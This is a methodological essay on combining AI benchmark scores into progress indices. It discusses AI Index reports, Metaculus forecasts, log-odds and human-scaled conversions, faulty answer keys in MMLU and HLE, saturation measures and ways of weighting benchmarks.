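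The curve in the example does not fully explain GPQA's gain of 48.9 percentage points. At 10 points of ability a year, no test in the example can gain more than about 24.5 percentage points in one year, about half of that gain. The 0.1 in the formula is arbitrary, however, and a larger number would make the curve steeper. A benchmark would have a steeper curve if its questions were all about equally hard, because a model that could answer one of them could soon answer most of the others. The jump on GPQA could therefore reflect faster progress, a steeper curve or the 21 months between the two models, and the plain average does not separate these explanations.

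### How the AI Index changed its benchmarks

Every edition of the AI Index summarises a year of record scores, though none publishes a single average of this kind. Readers often take the summary as a judgement on the pace of AI progress, and editions only a few years apart reached quite different conclusions.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* said that progress in language had outpaced the benchmarks that measure it, including SuperGLUE, and that scores on some of the largest image benchmarks were starting to level off. Researchers had built harder versions of ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, but the editors planned to wait a couple of years before charting them so that enough systems would have results. Waiting is a sensible way to get a usable trend, but it means that a new benchmark enters such a report only after models have made some of their early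 gains on it.

The 2023 edition, which covers 2022, described yearly improvement on many benchmarks as "marginal". Its chart of recent gains has 23 benchmarks, most of which are image or video tests and only seven of which are language tests. The median improvement over the year was 4%, and all but seven benchmarks improved by less than 5%. The ImageNet record rose by 0.1 points. Stanford HAI also left out SQuAD because it had no new records.

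These percentages are relative changes. A rise from 50 to 52 counts as 4%, and so does a rise from 90 to 93.6, although the second removes over a third of the remaining errors and the first removes a twenty-fifth. The median also doesn't reflect the size of the largest gains. MMLU rose from 60.0 to 75.2 in the same year, a relative gain of 25%, but the median would have been the same if MMLU had risen by 6%. "Marginal" fairly described the change on the typical benchmark in the chart, but not the progress the best language models made that year on a test where scores still had room to rise.

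Two years later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) took a very different tone. Its first main finding gives gains of 18.8 points on MMMU, which asks college-level questions that involve images, 48.9 on GPQA and 67.3 on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. All three benchmarks date from 2023, and scores on GPQA and SWE-bench started far below the ceiling. The two scores behind the SWE-bench gain, 4.4% and 71.7%, also come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI reported the 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked for unclear or unfair tasks and that did not exist in 2023. Some of the 67.3 points may therefore come from easier or better-specified tasks.

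Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) went further than the previous edition, saying that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating". Its examples include the 30-point gain on HLE and a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on an ordinary computer. It also says performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year.

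That last figure is probably a percentage of the human score rather than an ordinary test score. The chapter on technical performance gives the rise to nearly 100% while discussing a chart that shows each year's best result on each benchmark relative to the human score. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI lists about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the leading models of late 2025. If the chart's scale does apply, the models had nearly caught up with the human score but still failed a good share of the tasks. Copying 60 and 100 into a table of ordinary scores would then create a gain of 40 points that no model had made.

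The panel had almost completely changed by then. Of the seven language benchmarks in the 2023 chart, only MMLU still has its own section in the 2026 edition, though SuperGLUE still appears as a line in the chart of human comparisons. The 2026 edition replaces the tests of summarisation and film-review sentiment with HLE, harder mathematics and tasks that require a model to use software.

| Edition | Year covered | Benchmarks behind the summary | Reported gain |
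|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | 23 tests, mostly of images and video | Median of 4%, relative |
| 2025 | 2024 | MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench | 18.8, 48.9 and 67.3 points |
| 2026 | 2025 | HLE and OSWorld, among others | 30 and about 54 points |

This change in benchmarks alone could explain most of the contrast between "marginal" and "accelerating". The 2023 summary was dominated by old benchmarks near their ceilings, while later summaries highlighted new benchmarks with scores in or approaching the steep middle part of the curve. The models may well have improved faster too, but showing this requires gains from at least two periods on comparable tests. Comparing the headline numbers directly would even suggest a slowdown on difficult academic questions, since HLE's gain of 30 points is smaller than GPQA's 48.9 the year before.

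### A forecasting tournament on record scores

Forecasters faced the same problem in advance. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The resulting tournament offered prize money, and its questions covered record scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic measures, from six months to more than six years ahead.

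The record on SQuAD 2.0, one of the benchmarks, was 90.94 in June 2021 and had not changed by January 2022 or February 2023. The combined Metaculus forecasts for those dates were 90.74, 91.05 and 91.85, and the forecast for 2023 gave only about an 11% chance to a result as low as 90.94. The MMLU record rose by 15 points in 2022 alone, but a forecaster who treated SQuAD as a measure of AI progress would have concluded that language models had not improved for 20 months.

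The result was similar on WikiSQL, which tests whether a model can turn an English question into a database query. Its record was 87.8 in June 2021 and still 87.8 in February 2023, when the forecast for that month was 91.6. But the SuperGLUE forecast for June 2021 was exactly right at 90.4. It was made only about four months ahead, on a benchmark where scores had almost stopped changing.

Forecasters instead underestimated progress on several image benchmarks. COCO tests whether a system can find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. Forecasters expected a record of 58.9 in January 2022, but the result was 63.3. On some shorter-term questions, they appear to have assumed that a record that had not changed for a few months would stay the same.

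In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed forecasts for the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, checking where each result fell in the range of outcomes that forecasters had considered possible. If forecasts are unbiased, results should land in the upper and lower halves of that range about equally often. Across all questions they roughly did, because two opposite errors cancelled out. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly than they expected.

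Prieto points out problems with reading this as evidence that AI does better on tests than in the world. One of the computing measures covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over a few months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasts were not very accurate in any case. About 70% of them beat a forecast that treats every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average accuracy score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site.

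The tournament also had two indices that each combined image results into one number. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) covered systems that name what a picture shows. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2020) covered systems that locate objects in a picture. Both indices rose well above 100, so neither is a simple average of percentage scores, and a point on either is not a percentage point. The table compares the median forecast with the result.

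| Index | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2021 | 116 | 118.29 |
| Image classification | January 2022 | 124 | 121.13 |
| Image classification | February 2023 | 131 | 128.94 |
| Object detection | June 2021 | 123 | 121.81 |
| Object detection | January 2022 | 128 | 124.32 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 135 | 135.27 |

Most of each index's level was already known when people made their forecasts, so what they had to predict was the change. Every forecast was within 3% of the result, but some errors were at least as large as the recent change in the index. Metaculus forecasters overestimated the image classification index for January 2022 by 2.9 points, when it had risen by only 2.8 points in the previous seven months. On another Metaculus question for the same date, the object detection forecast missed by 3.7 points, when that index had risen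 by 2.5.

The longer forecasts did better by this standard. Between January 2022 and February 2023, the image classification index rose by 7.8 points, and the Metaculus forecast was about 2 points too high. The object detection index rose by 11 points, and the median Metaculus forecast was off by less than one point. Forecasters had made both predictions by April 2021, almost two years ahead. Six results from two related indices are only weak evidence that composites are easier to predict than single records, though this would make sense if surprises on different benchmarks partly cancel out.

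The last questions in both series resolve in mid-December 2026 and will be a much harder test. For image classification, the median forecast on Metaculus is 204, with half of the probability between 176 and 247. To reach 204, the index would have to grow about 13% a year from its February 2023 value, compared with about 5% a year between June 2021 and February 2023. For object detection, the Metaculus median of 188 implies growth of about 9% a year, compared with 6.5% earlier. Forecasters therefore expected both indices to grow faster than before, especially image classification, which had been growing more slowly.

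## Putting different scores on one scale

A plain average gives a point on every benchmark the same weight, although points on different benchmarks may have little in common. One point is about two questions on GPQA Diamond and 25 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU but close to nothing on a test that asks for a number. A rise from 50% to 51% removes 2% of a model's errors, while a rise from 98% to 99% removes half.

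An index builder can convert the scores before averaging them. The usual conversions correct for guessing, measure the share of errors removed, take log-odds, or compare each score with a human score. The choice of conversion often changes which of two gains is larger.

### Guessing, errors removed and log-odds

The correction for guessing subtracts what a model would score by chance:

$$s_g = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

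Here *s* is the score as a fraction and *g* is the chance of guessing right, which is 0.25 with four options. GPT-3's 26% on the college chemistry questions in MMLU becomes 1.3%, and its overall 43.9% becomes 25.2%. On a four-option test, the correction multiplies every gain by 4/3. The correction can therefore change how gains compare between benchmarks with different numbers of options, but not how two gains compare on the same benchmark.

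The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the options. But a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and a model can do worse than chance when a wrong option is tempting. For this reason, Land and Bikel (2026) let the lowest chance of a correct answer vary from question to question when they fitted curves to the answers of 114 models in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

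The share of remaining errors removed is

$$e = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{1 - s_1}$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> is the old score and *s*<sub>2</sub> the new one. A rise from 90% to 95% removes half of the errors. Correcting for guessing first makes no difference, because it stretches the gain and the remaining errors by the same factor. (Averaging these shares gives more weight to benchmarks with less headroom.) The measure works badly at low scores. A model that goes from 5% to 10% has doubled its right answers, but has removed only about 5% of its errors.

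Log-odds start from the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This ratio is 1 at a score of 50%, 1.5 at 60%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The log-odds are its natural logarithm:

$$L = \ln\frac{s}{1 - s}$$

Equal gains in log-odds multiply the ratio of correct to incorrect answers by equal amounts. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies this ratio by 2.1, as does going from 5% to 10%. Log-odds therefore stretch differences near 0% as much as differences near 100%.

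| Gain | Points | Points after correction for guessing (four options) | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 13.3 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 6.7 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.3 | 50% | 0.70 |

Measured in percentage points, a rise from 98% to 99% is a tenth the size of a rise from 50% to 60%, but measured in log-odds it is 1.7 times the size.

If scores follow the S-shaped curve used for the three artificial tests, log-odds are the right scale, because they rise as steadily as ability does, by 1.0 a year on every test. Real benchmarks are less regular, and if one has a steeper curve than another, the same improvement in a model produces a larger gain in log-odds on the steeper one. GPQA Diamond's jump in 2024, from 38.8% to 87.7%, is 2.42 in log-odds, still far more than any other gain among the five benchmarks averaged earlier.

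The MMLU records show how much the scale can matter for a trend. This table uses GPT-4's 86.4% as the 2023 record because Gemini Ultra needed 32 samples per question to reach 90.0%.

| Gain on MMLU | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 11.1 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 5.9 |
| Log-odds | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In points, progress on MMLU slowed sharply after 2022. In log-odds, it was nearly steady for three years.

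Similarly, the average gain across the live benchmarks fell from 25.6 points in 2024 to 18.1 in 2025, but hardly changed in log-odds, going from 1.35 to 1.32. (With GPT-4's score as the 2023 record on MMLU, the 2024 figure would be 1.53, making 2025 a modest slowdown.) Much of the 2025 figure comes from HLE, where the record rose from 8.8% to 38.8%, a gain of 1.88 in log-odds. That gain calls for caution because HLE was built by rejecting questions that existing models could answer, which made the starting score artificially low, and log-odds magnify the effect.

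Log-odds also magnify chance variation near the ends of the scale. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, going from 98% to 99% takes two more right answers. If the questions are a random sample and the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the log-odds gain (the typical size of chance variation) is about 0.88, which is larger than the gain. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the standard error is 0.20, or half the gain.

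### Human scores and the Dynabench chart

The best-known charts of AI progress use human performance as the common scale. In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks whose questions keep changing as models improve. To show why fixed benchmarks were not enough, they drew a chart of how quickly AI systems had caught up with people on a variety of tests. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post for the company Contextual AI, Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart and gave its formula:

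$$h = \frac{X - H}{|S - H|}$$

*X* is a model's score, *H* is the human score and *S* is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line starts at −1 and crosses 0 when a model matches the human score.

Scientists and journalists reused the 2021 chart widely, including in an article in *Science*. It was probably popular because it puts tests with different metrics into one picture, and because most readers understand at once what crossing the human line means. The more recent lines were also much steeper than the old ones.

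For the 2023 version, Kiela and his co-authors added newer language benchmarks. The lines for the harder tests that followed GLUE and SuperGLUE were slightly less steep, partly because researchers had begun testing models with few or no worked examples. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was basically solved, and models still scored relatively low only on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

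Whether a model is above or below the human line can depend on which humans took the test. On the original GPQA, GPT-4 scored 39%, experts 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access 34%. If the experts' score is the line, GPT-4 starts at −1, and a later model that scores 52% is halfway to the line at −0.5. If the non-experts' score is the line, GPT-4 is already above it at +1, and the later model is at +3.6.

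The formula also changes how much a point counts. On SuperGLUE the first score was 71.5 and the human score 89.8, so one point moves the line by 0.055. On MMLU the first score was 48.9 and the estimate for experts was also 89.8, so one point moves it by 0.024. In an average of human-scaled scores, a point on SuperGLUE would count more than twice as much as a point on MMLU, because SuperGLUE's first score was closer to the human score.

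Human scaling is useful for showing when models passed a particular group of people on a particular test, but it is a poor way to measure the pace of progress. Like the correction for guessing, it is linear, so it doesn't correct for the flattening of scores near 100%. The human scores are also often unreliable. Akhtar and colleagues leave them out of their definition of saturation because researchers often lack them or measure them inconsistently.

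### Wrong answer keys

Log-odds and the share of errors removed both assume that a perfect model would score 100%, but it would score lower if some of the official answers are wrong.

*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how models explain their answers to 300 MMLU questions, gives an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU's answer key, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. Correcting a key is also hard. Fourteen experts re-annotated part of MMLU to make MMLU-Redux, a corrected version. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared 100 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU-Redux with a separate set of corrections and still found a slight inconsistency.

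Faults can also lie in the wording or the grading. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers nine benchmarks and looks for ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". In the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, many keys treat depreciation and percentage growth as if they were linear. (A car that loses 10% of its value each year is worth 81% of its price after two years, not 80%.)

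HLE probably has far more errors than MMLU. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, checked HLE's chemistry and biology questions. About 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The benchmark's organisers later ran their own check and found an error rate of about 18%.

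The most thorough check is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Of the 2,500 questions, they passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation that comes with an answer, which has no effect on scores, and the reviewers could not settle the uncertain questions, so these figures do not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong.

Their test results allow a rough estimate of how many faults affected scoring. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 scored about 10 points higher on the corrected set than on the original. On the questions whose wording or answer changed, it scored 38 points higher. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

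The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faults and propose repairs, which could favour the answers that models tend to give. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions but 29% on the full corrected set. This gap could also arise because the repairs covered only mathematics, computing and the natural sciences, where the models may be stronger.

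Wrong answer keys also spread from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel examined 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted one curve on which agreement with the official answer rises with model strength and another on which it falls. They then ranked the questions by how much better the second curve fitted. Excluding questions with no clear answer, 95% of the top 200 had a wrong key. These verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which based them on the judgements of several strong models, rather than from human experts. Some of the errors had come unchanged from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. An index builder who replaces an old benchmark with a new one that reuses its questions may therefore inherit its errors.

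A model can score above the ceiling if it has learned the answer key's errors. One tested model, which developers use to rate other models' output, matched the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark as possible causes.

### What a 95% ceiling does to log-odds

Suppose that 5% of the answer keys are wrong and that a model which answers every question correctly scores 95%. The formula for log-odds then needs the ceiling *c* in place of 1:

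$$L_c = \ln\frac{s}{c - s}$$

If a benchmark's assumed ceiling is 95%, a model that scores 94% is 1 point short of the ceiling, though it is 6 points short of 100%. Measuring the score against the ceiling instead of 100% raises its log-odds from 2.75 to 4.54. For scores this close to the ceiling, small changes in the assumed ceiling make a large difference to the log-odds.

| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds of a model scoring 94% |
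|---|---|
| 100% | 2.75 |
| 97% | 3.44 |
| 96% | 3.85 |
| 95% | 4.54 |

The log-odds would be infinite at a score of 95% and undefined above it. On a multiple-choice test, the builder can also allow for guessing by replacing *s* in the numerator with *s* − *g*, where *g* is the score expected from guessing. With four options, this lowers the last figure in the table to 4.23.

If 6.7% of the answers in MMLU's key are wrong, its ceiling is about 93.3%. Measured against that ceiling, the gains in log-odds for 2021 to 2024 become 0.49, 0.84, 1.10 and 2.00. Progress now appears to accelerate, whereas the same records showed a slowdown in points and nearly steady progress in ordinary log-odds. The 2024 gain is not very reliable, because that year's record of 92.3% is only one point below the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 95%, the gain would be 1.22 instead of 2.00.

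The true ceiling is rarely known this precisely. A model may match some wrong answer keys by luck, and reviewers disagree about which keys are wrong. A sensible rule is to stop counting a benchmark once the record score is within a few points of the likely ceiling, because by then the measured gain depends more on the estimate of the ceiling than on the models.

Changing the scale does not make every small gain look large, however. The ImageNet record rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, from 91%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. That is a gain of 0.01 in ordinary log-odds, and still only 0.11 if we assume a maximum score of 92%.

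### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and proposed a way to decide when a benchmark has stopped being useful. They call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are near the ceiling and too close to tell apart. Calculating their index takes five steps, shown here for Math-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

1. Take the best and the fifth-best scores. On Math-500 these are 99.2% and 98.2%, a gap of 0.010 as a fraction.
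2. Replace the number of questions *n* by its square root, which for Math-500 is 22.4.
3. Estimate the uncertainty in the gap:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1 - s_1) + s_5(1 - s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

   For Math-500 this gives 0.034.

4. Divide the gap by the uncertainty to get *R*, which is 0.30.
5. Calculate exp(−*R*²), which is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues class anything from 0.9 upwards as very high saturation.

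The index measures only the first half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top models are always close to it. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly gets new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best scores are only around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as probable stagnation, which better models may end. In their conference summary of the study, they note that this happened on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where scores were stuck until new kinds of model appeared.

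A cluster of scores far below 100% could also mean that nobody can do much better. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that the maximum reliability on a task depends on how far the question determines the answer. An arithmetic question determines its answer completely, but the best answer to a creative writing prompt depends partly on the reader. Majumdar applied the saturation index to several kinds of benchmark. All the highly saturated mathematics tests had top scores near 100%, while most writing benchmarks and some ambiguous question-answering tests were saturated well below that. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if the models had merely stagnated on the harder tasks.

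The classes also don't match the definition. Akhtar and colleagues treat the top models as statistically alike if the gap between them is less than 1.96 times its uncertainty. On HLE, *R* is 1.23, so the top five models count as alike, but the index is 0.22, which puts the benchmark in the low-saturation class. The index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

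Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether certain features protect a benchmark from saturation.

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Association with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | All 60 | Older benchmarks are more saturated |
| Number of questions | All 60 | Larger benchmarks are less saturated |
| Who wrote the questions | Experts, crowdworkers or programs | Expert-written ones are less saturated at similar ages |
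| Private test questions | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 with fixed options, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No clear difference |
| Languages | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual ones are less saturated, but also younger |
| Citations | Those with citation counts | No clear link after allowing for age |

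Age and size had the most consistent effects when the features were analysed together. But the effect of size is partly built into the formula. A larger test has a smaller uncertainty in step 3, so the same gap between models gives a lower index. More questions help to tell models apart, but the data are not enough to show that large benchmarks stay useful longer for any other reason.

The result for private tests is surprising, because keeping questions secret should limit contamination. However, the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The advantage of expert-written questions is also uncertain, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Benchmarks with documented faults, including wrong answer keys and contamination, were more saturated than the others, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared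 with 30.9 for the others.

All these comparisons use the scores available at one time, so they show which kinds of benchmark are saturated now but not how quickly that happened. A test that models solved within a year of its release looks the same in these data as one that took them eight years to solve.

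## Choosing the weights

Once the scores are on one scale, the builder has to decide how much each benchmark counts. The average yearly gain then becomes a weighted average:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\left(s_{i,t} - s_{i,t-1}\right), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of benchmark *i*, its share in the index. In the plain average, every weight is 1/*N*.

The weights matter because benchmarks gain different amounts. Progress on old benchmarks slows near their ceilings while progress on newer ones is still speeding up, so moving weight from old benchmarks to new ones can turn a slowdown in the average into an acceleration.

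### A reversal on the three artificial tests

In the earlier example of three artificial tests, ability rises by 10 every year. The table shows two of those years and lists the weights from the easiest test to the hardest.

| | Ability 140 to 150 | Ability 150 to 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the easiest test | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Gain on the middle test | 23.1 | 15.0 |
| Gain on the hardest test | 15.0 | 23.1 |
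| Average, equal weights | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Average, weights of 10, 30 and 60% | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| Average, weights of 60, 30 and 10% | 12.7 | 8.6 |

Ability rose at the same pace in both years, but progress appears to slow with equal weights and to speed up with most of the weight on the hardest test.

Moderate weights are enough to reverse the result. If the two easier tests share the remaining weight equally, the index shows acceleration when the hardest test has more than about 43% of the total weight. Of all possible sets of weights, about a third produce an acceleration and the rest a slowdown.

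The reversal disappears in log-odds because all three tests gain the same amount every year. Gains on real benchmarks aren't this uniform on any scale, so the weights still matter.

### Equal weights

Weighting every benchmark equally is easy to explain and leaves the builder little room to influence the result. It is also the usual choice when nobody can justify other weights, as with SuperGLUE.

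When benchmarks are weighted equally, the ones whose scores move most dominate the average gain. In the live panel for 2024, MMLU and GPQA Diamond each had half the weight, but GPQA Diamond accounted for about 96% of the average gain.

A builder could instead count every *question* equally, which means weighting each benchmark by its number of questions. This seems as neutral as weighting benchmarks equally, and it has some statistical justification because scores on larger tests are less noisy. But it reverses the trend on the live benchmarks. The average gain rises from 2.9 points in 2024 to 28.2 in 2025, whereas with equal weights per benchmark it falls from 25.6 to 18.1. This happens because the larger test determines most of each year's average. In 2024, MMLU's 15,908 questions get almost 99% of the weight and GPQA Diamond's 198 get about 1%. In 2025, HLE's 2,500 questions get 93%.

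The number of questions in a benchmark depends mostly on how expensive they are to write. MMLU has about 80 times as many questions as GPQA Diamond, but there is no reason to think it is 80 times as informative about progress. Question counts are therefore better for estimating the error in a benchmark's score than for setting the benchmark's weight.

### Skill groups and double counting

Weighting every benchmark equally counts a skill more than once when several benchmarks test it. Suppose a panel has five mathematics tests and one reading test. In the first year, scores rise by 10 points on each mathematics test and by 2 points on the reading test. In the second year, they rise by 8 points on all six. The average gain falls from 8.7 to 8.0 points, even though progress quadrupled in reading and slowed only a little in mathematics.

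The simplest remedy is to average within each skill group and then across groups:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\left(s_{i,t} - s_{i,t-1}\right)$$

where *K* is the number of groups and *n*<sub>*k*</sub> is the number of benchmarks in group *k*. Mathematics and reading now count for half each, and the average gain rises from 6.0 to 8.0.

Grouping has drawbacks too. The single reading test now has half the weight, so its flaws affect the index more. If chance errors are independent and equally large on all six tests, the error in the average over groups is about a third larger than the error in the plain average. The builder also has to decide how to group the tests, which changes the weights. Splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry, for example, reduces reading from half of the index to a third.

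Statistical methods can set the weights without any groups, but they do not all reduce double counting. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If a single general ability drives most scores, this combination should measure it well. But the method gives the most weight to benchmarks that agree with many others, so five versions of one test reinforce one another. (A fitted model such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also implies weights, though nobody sets them by hand.)

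A method called CRITIC works the other way. It gives a measure more weight if it varies a lot and if it disagrees with the other measures:

$$w_i \propto \sigma_i \sum_{j}\left(1 - r_{ij}\right)$$

Here *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the standard deviation of the scores on benchmark *i*, and *r*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the correlation between the scores on benchmarks *i* and *j*. The next table shows each method applied to the example, assuming that the mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and 0.3 with the reading test, and that scores on all the tests have the same standard deviation.

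| Method | Weight of the reading test | Gain, first year | Gain, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | 7.5% | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Equal per benchmark | 16.7% | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| CRITIC | 38.9% | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Equal per skill group | 50% | 6.0 | 8.0 |

CRITIC gives more weight to benchmarks that disagree with the others, even when they disagree because many of their answer keys are wrong. Anyone using it should check the outliers by hand first.

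A more modest remedy is to keep only one or two benchmarks from any group whose scores correlate very highly with each other. The builder should calculate these correlations among models from the same period. Across models from several years, nearly all benchmarks correlate strongly because newer models are better at most things.

Any average, grouped or not, also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems:

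$$I = \prod_{i} x_i^{\,w_i}$$

A geometric mean gives extra weight to the weakest skill. With two equally weighted skills, a system that scores 50 on both gets an index of 50, while a system that scores 90 and 10 gets only 30. Raising the second system's weak skill from 10 to 20 adds 12.4 points to the index, but raising its strong skill from 90 to 100 adds only 1.6. This weighting suits a builder who wants to know whether a system can do a whole job alone. It is awkward for tracking progress, though, because a new benchmark with scores near zero pulls the index down, and a single score of zero makes the index zero.

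### Weighting by research activity

Another option is to weight each benchmark by how much researchers use it:

$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

where *n*<sub>*i*</sub> might be the number of results that researchers have reported on benchmark *i*. If thirty teams have tried to beat a record, it is probably close to what was possible at the time. A record from a single team may say more about that team. Heavy use also suggests that experts find the benchmark worthwhile.

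Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built an index on this principle from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, including Atari games and machine translation as well as language tests. They modelled it on stock market indices and gave more weight to benchmarks with more contributions. Their machine-learning measures, including the index, doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, while the numbers of papers and patents doubled every ten years. But the index rises when new benchmarks appear, so some of its growth comes from researchers creating more tests.

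Activity weights can overstate progress because researchers prefer benchmarks on which they can still set records. Suppose scores rise 12 points on a popular benchmark with 30 results and 2 points on a neglected one with 5 results. The plain average gain is 7 points, but the activity-weighted average is 10.6. If the neglected benchmark tests something that models are bad at, the weighted average hides that weakness.

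Papers are also spread very unevenly across datasets. In the data Ott and colleagues analysed, weighting by paper count would give half of the total weight to the most popular tenth of language datasets.

A popular benchmark may also have little left to measure. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for 117 models from developers' reports. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, was one of the most reported tests, with scores for 61 of the models, but its rating for remaining headroom was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

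### Headroom and power to separate models

A builder can avoid nearly solved benchmarks by weighting each one by its headroom, the distance between the record and the ceiling *c*:

$$w_i \propto c_i - s_{i,t-1}$$

The formula uses the previous year's record, so a large gain cannot affect its own weight. It also phases out old benchmarks, so no one has to choose when to drop them.

But a test with a lot of headroom can be a poor measure of progress. In the artificial example, headroom weights also produce a false acceleration, with gains of 17.1 and then 20.1 points in the two years discussed above. A test that is far too hard has the most headroom, yet its scores hardly move. The same is true of a test with a bad answer key. If 18% of HLE's official answers are wrong, as its organisers estimated, up to 18 points of its apparent headroom are unavailable, and an index builder who assumes a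 ceiling of 100% will give it too much weight for years.

The builder wants a benchmark that separates models well, which in the artificial example means one with a score near 50%, where *s*(1 − *s*) is largest. The next table compares equal weights with weights proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), again using the previous year's scores.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
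| Gain, equal weights | 10.5 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| Gain, weights by *s*(1 − *s*) | 19.6 | 19.9 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 12.4 |

The second row is much closer to the true flat line, falling sharply only in year 7, when two of the three tests start the year above 95%. Changing the weights can't make up for the lack of a harder test.

These weights work so well partly because the example satisfies their assumptions exactly. With real benchmarks, nobody knows the curve, and a builder has to use the spread of models' scores to estimate how well each benchmark separates them. That spread depends on which models are in the data. Adding a few very weak models makes almost any benchmark look good at separating models, even if the best ones are all tied. Noise also increases the spread.

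### Scoring the benchmarks before weighting them

The Benchmark Health Index combines these ideas. It rates benchmarks, not models, and a builder could use the ratings to select a panel or to weight it. Zhu and colleagues began with 416 candidate tests from the technical reports of models released between 2025 and April 2026. They dropped those with results for fewer than three models and kept 158 after further checks.

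Each benchmark gets three scores between 0 and 1.

- **Discrimination** combines two measures. One is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. The other is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores.
- **Headroom** is mostly 1 minus the average score, with more able models counting more. A fifth of it comes from extending the recent trend in scores by 30 days.
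- **Adoption** is the square root of the share of models with a reported score, again with more able models counting more.

When rating a benchmark, Zhu and colleagues judge each model's ability by its results on all the other benchmarks, so that the benchmark doesn't help set the standard for its own rating. They then combine the three scores with CRITIC.

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Headroom | Adoption | Overall | Rank of 158 |
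|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
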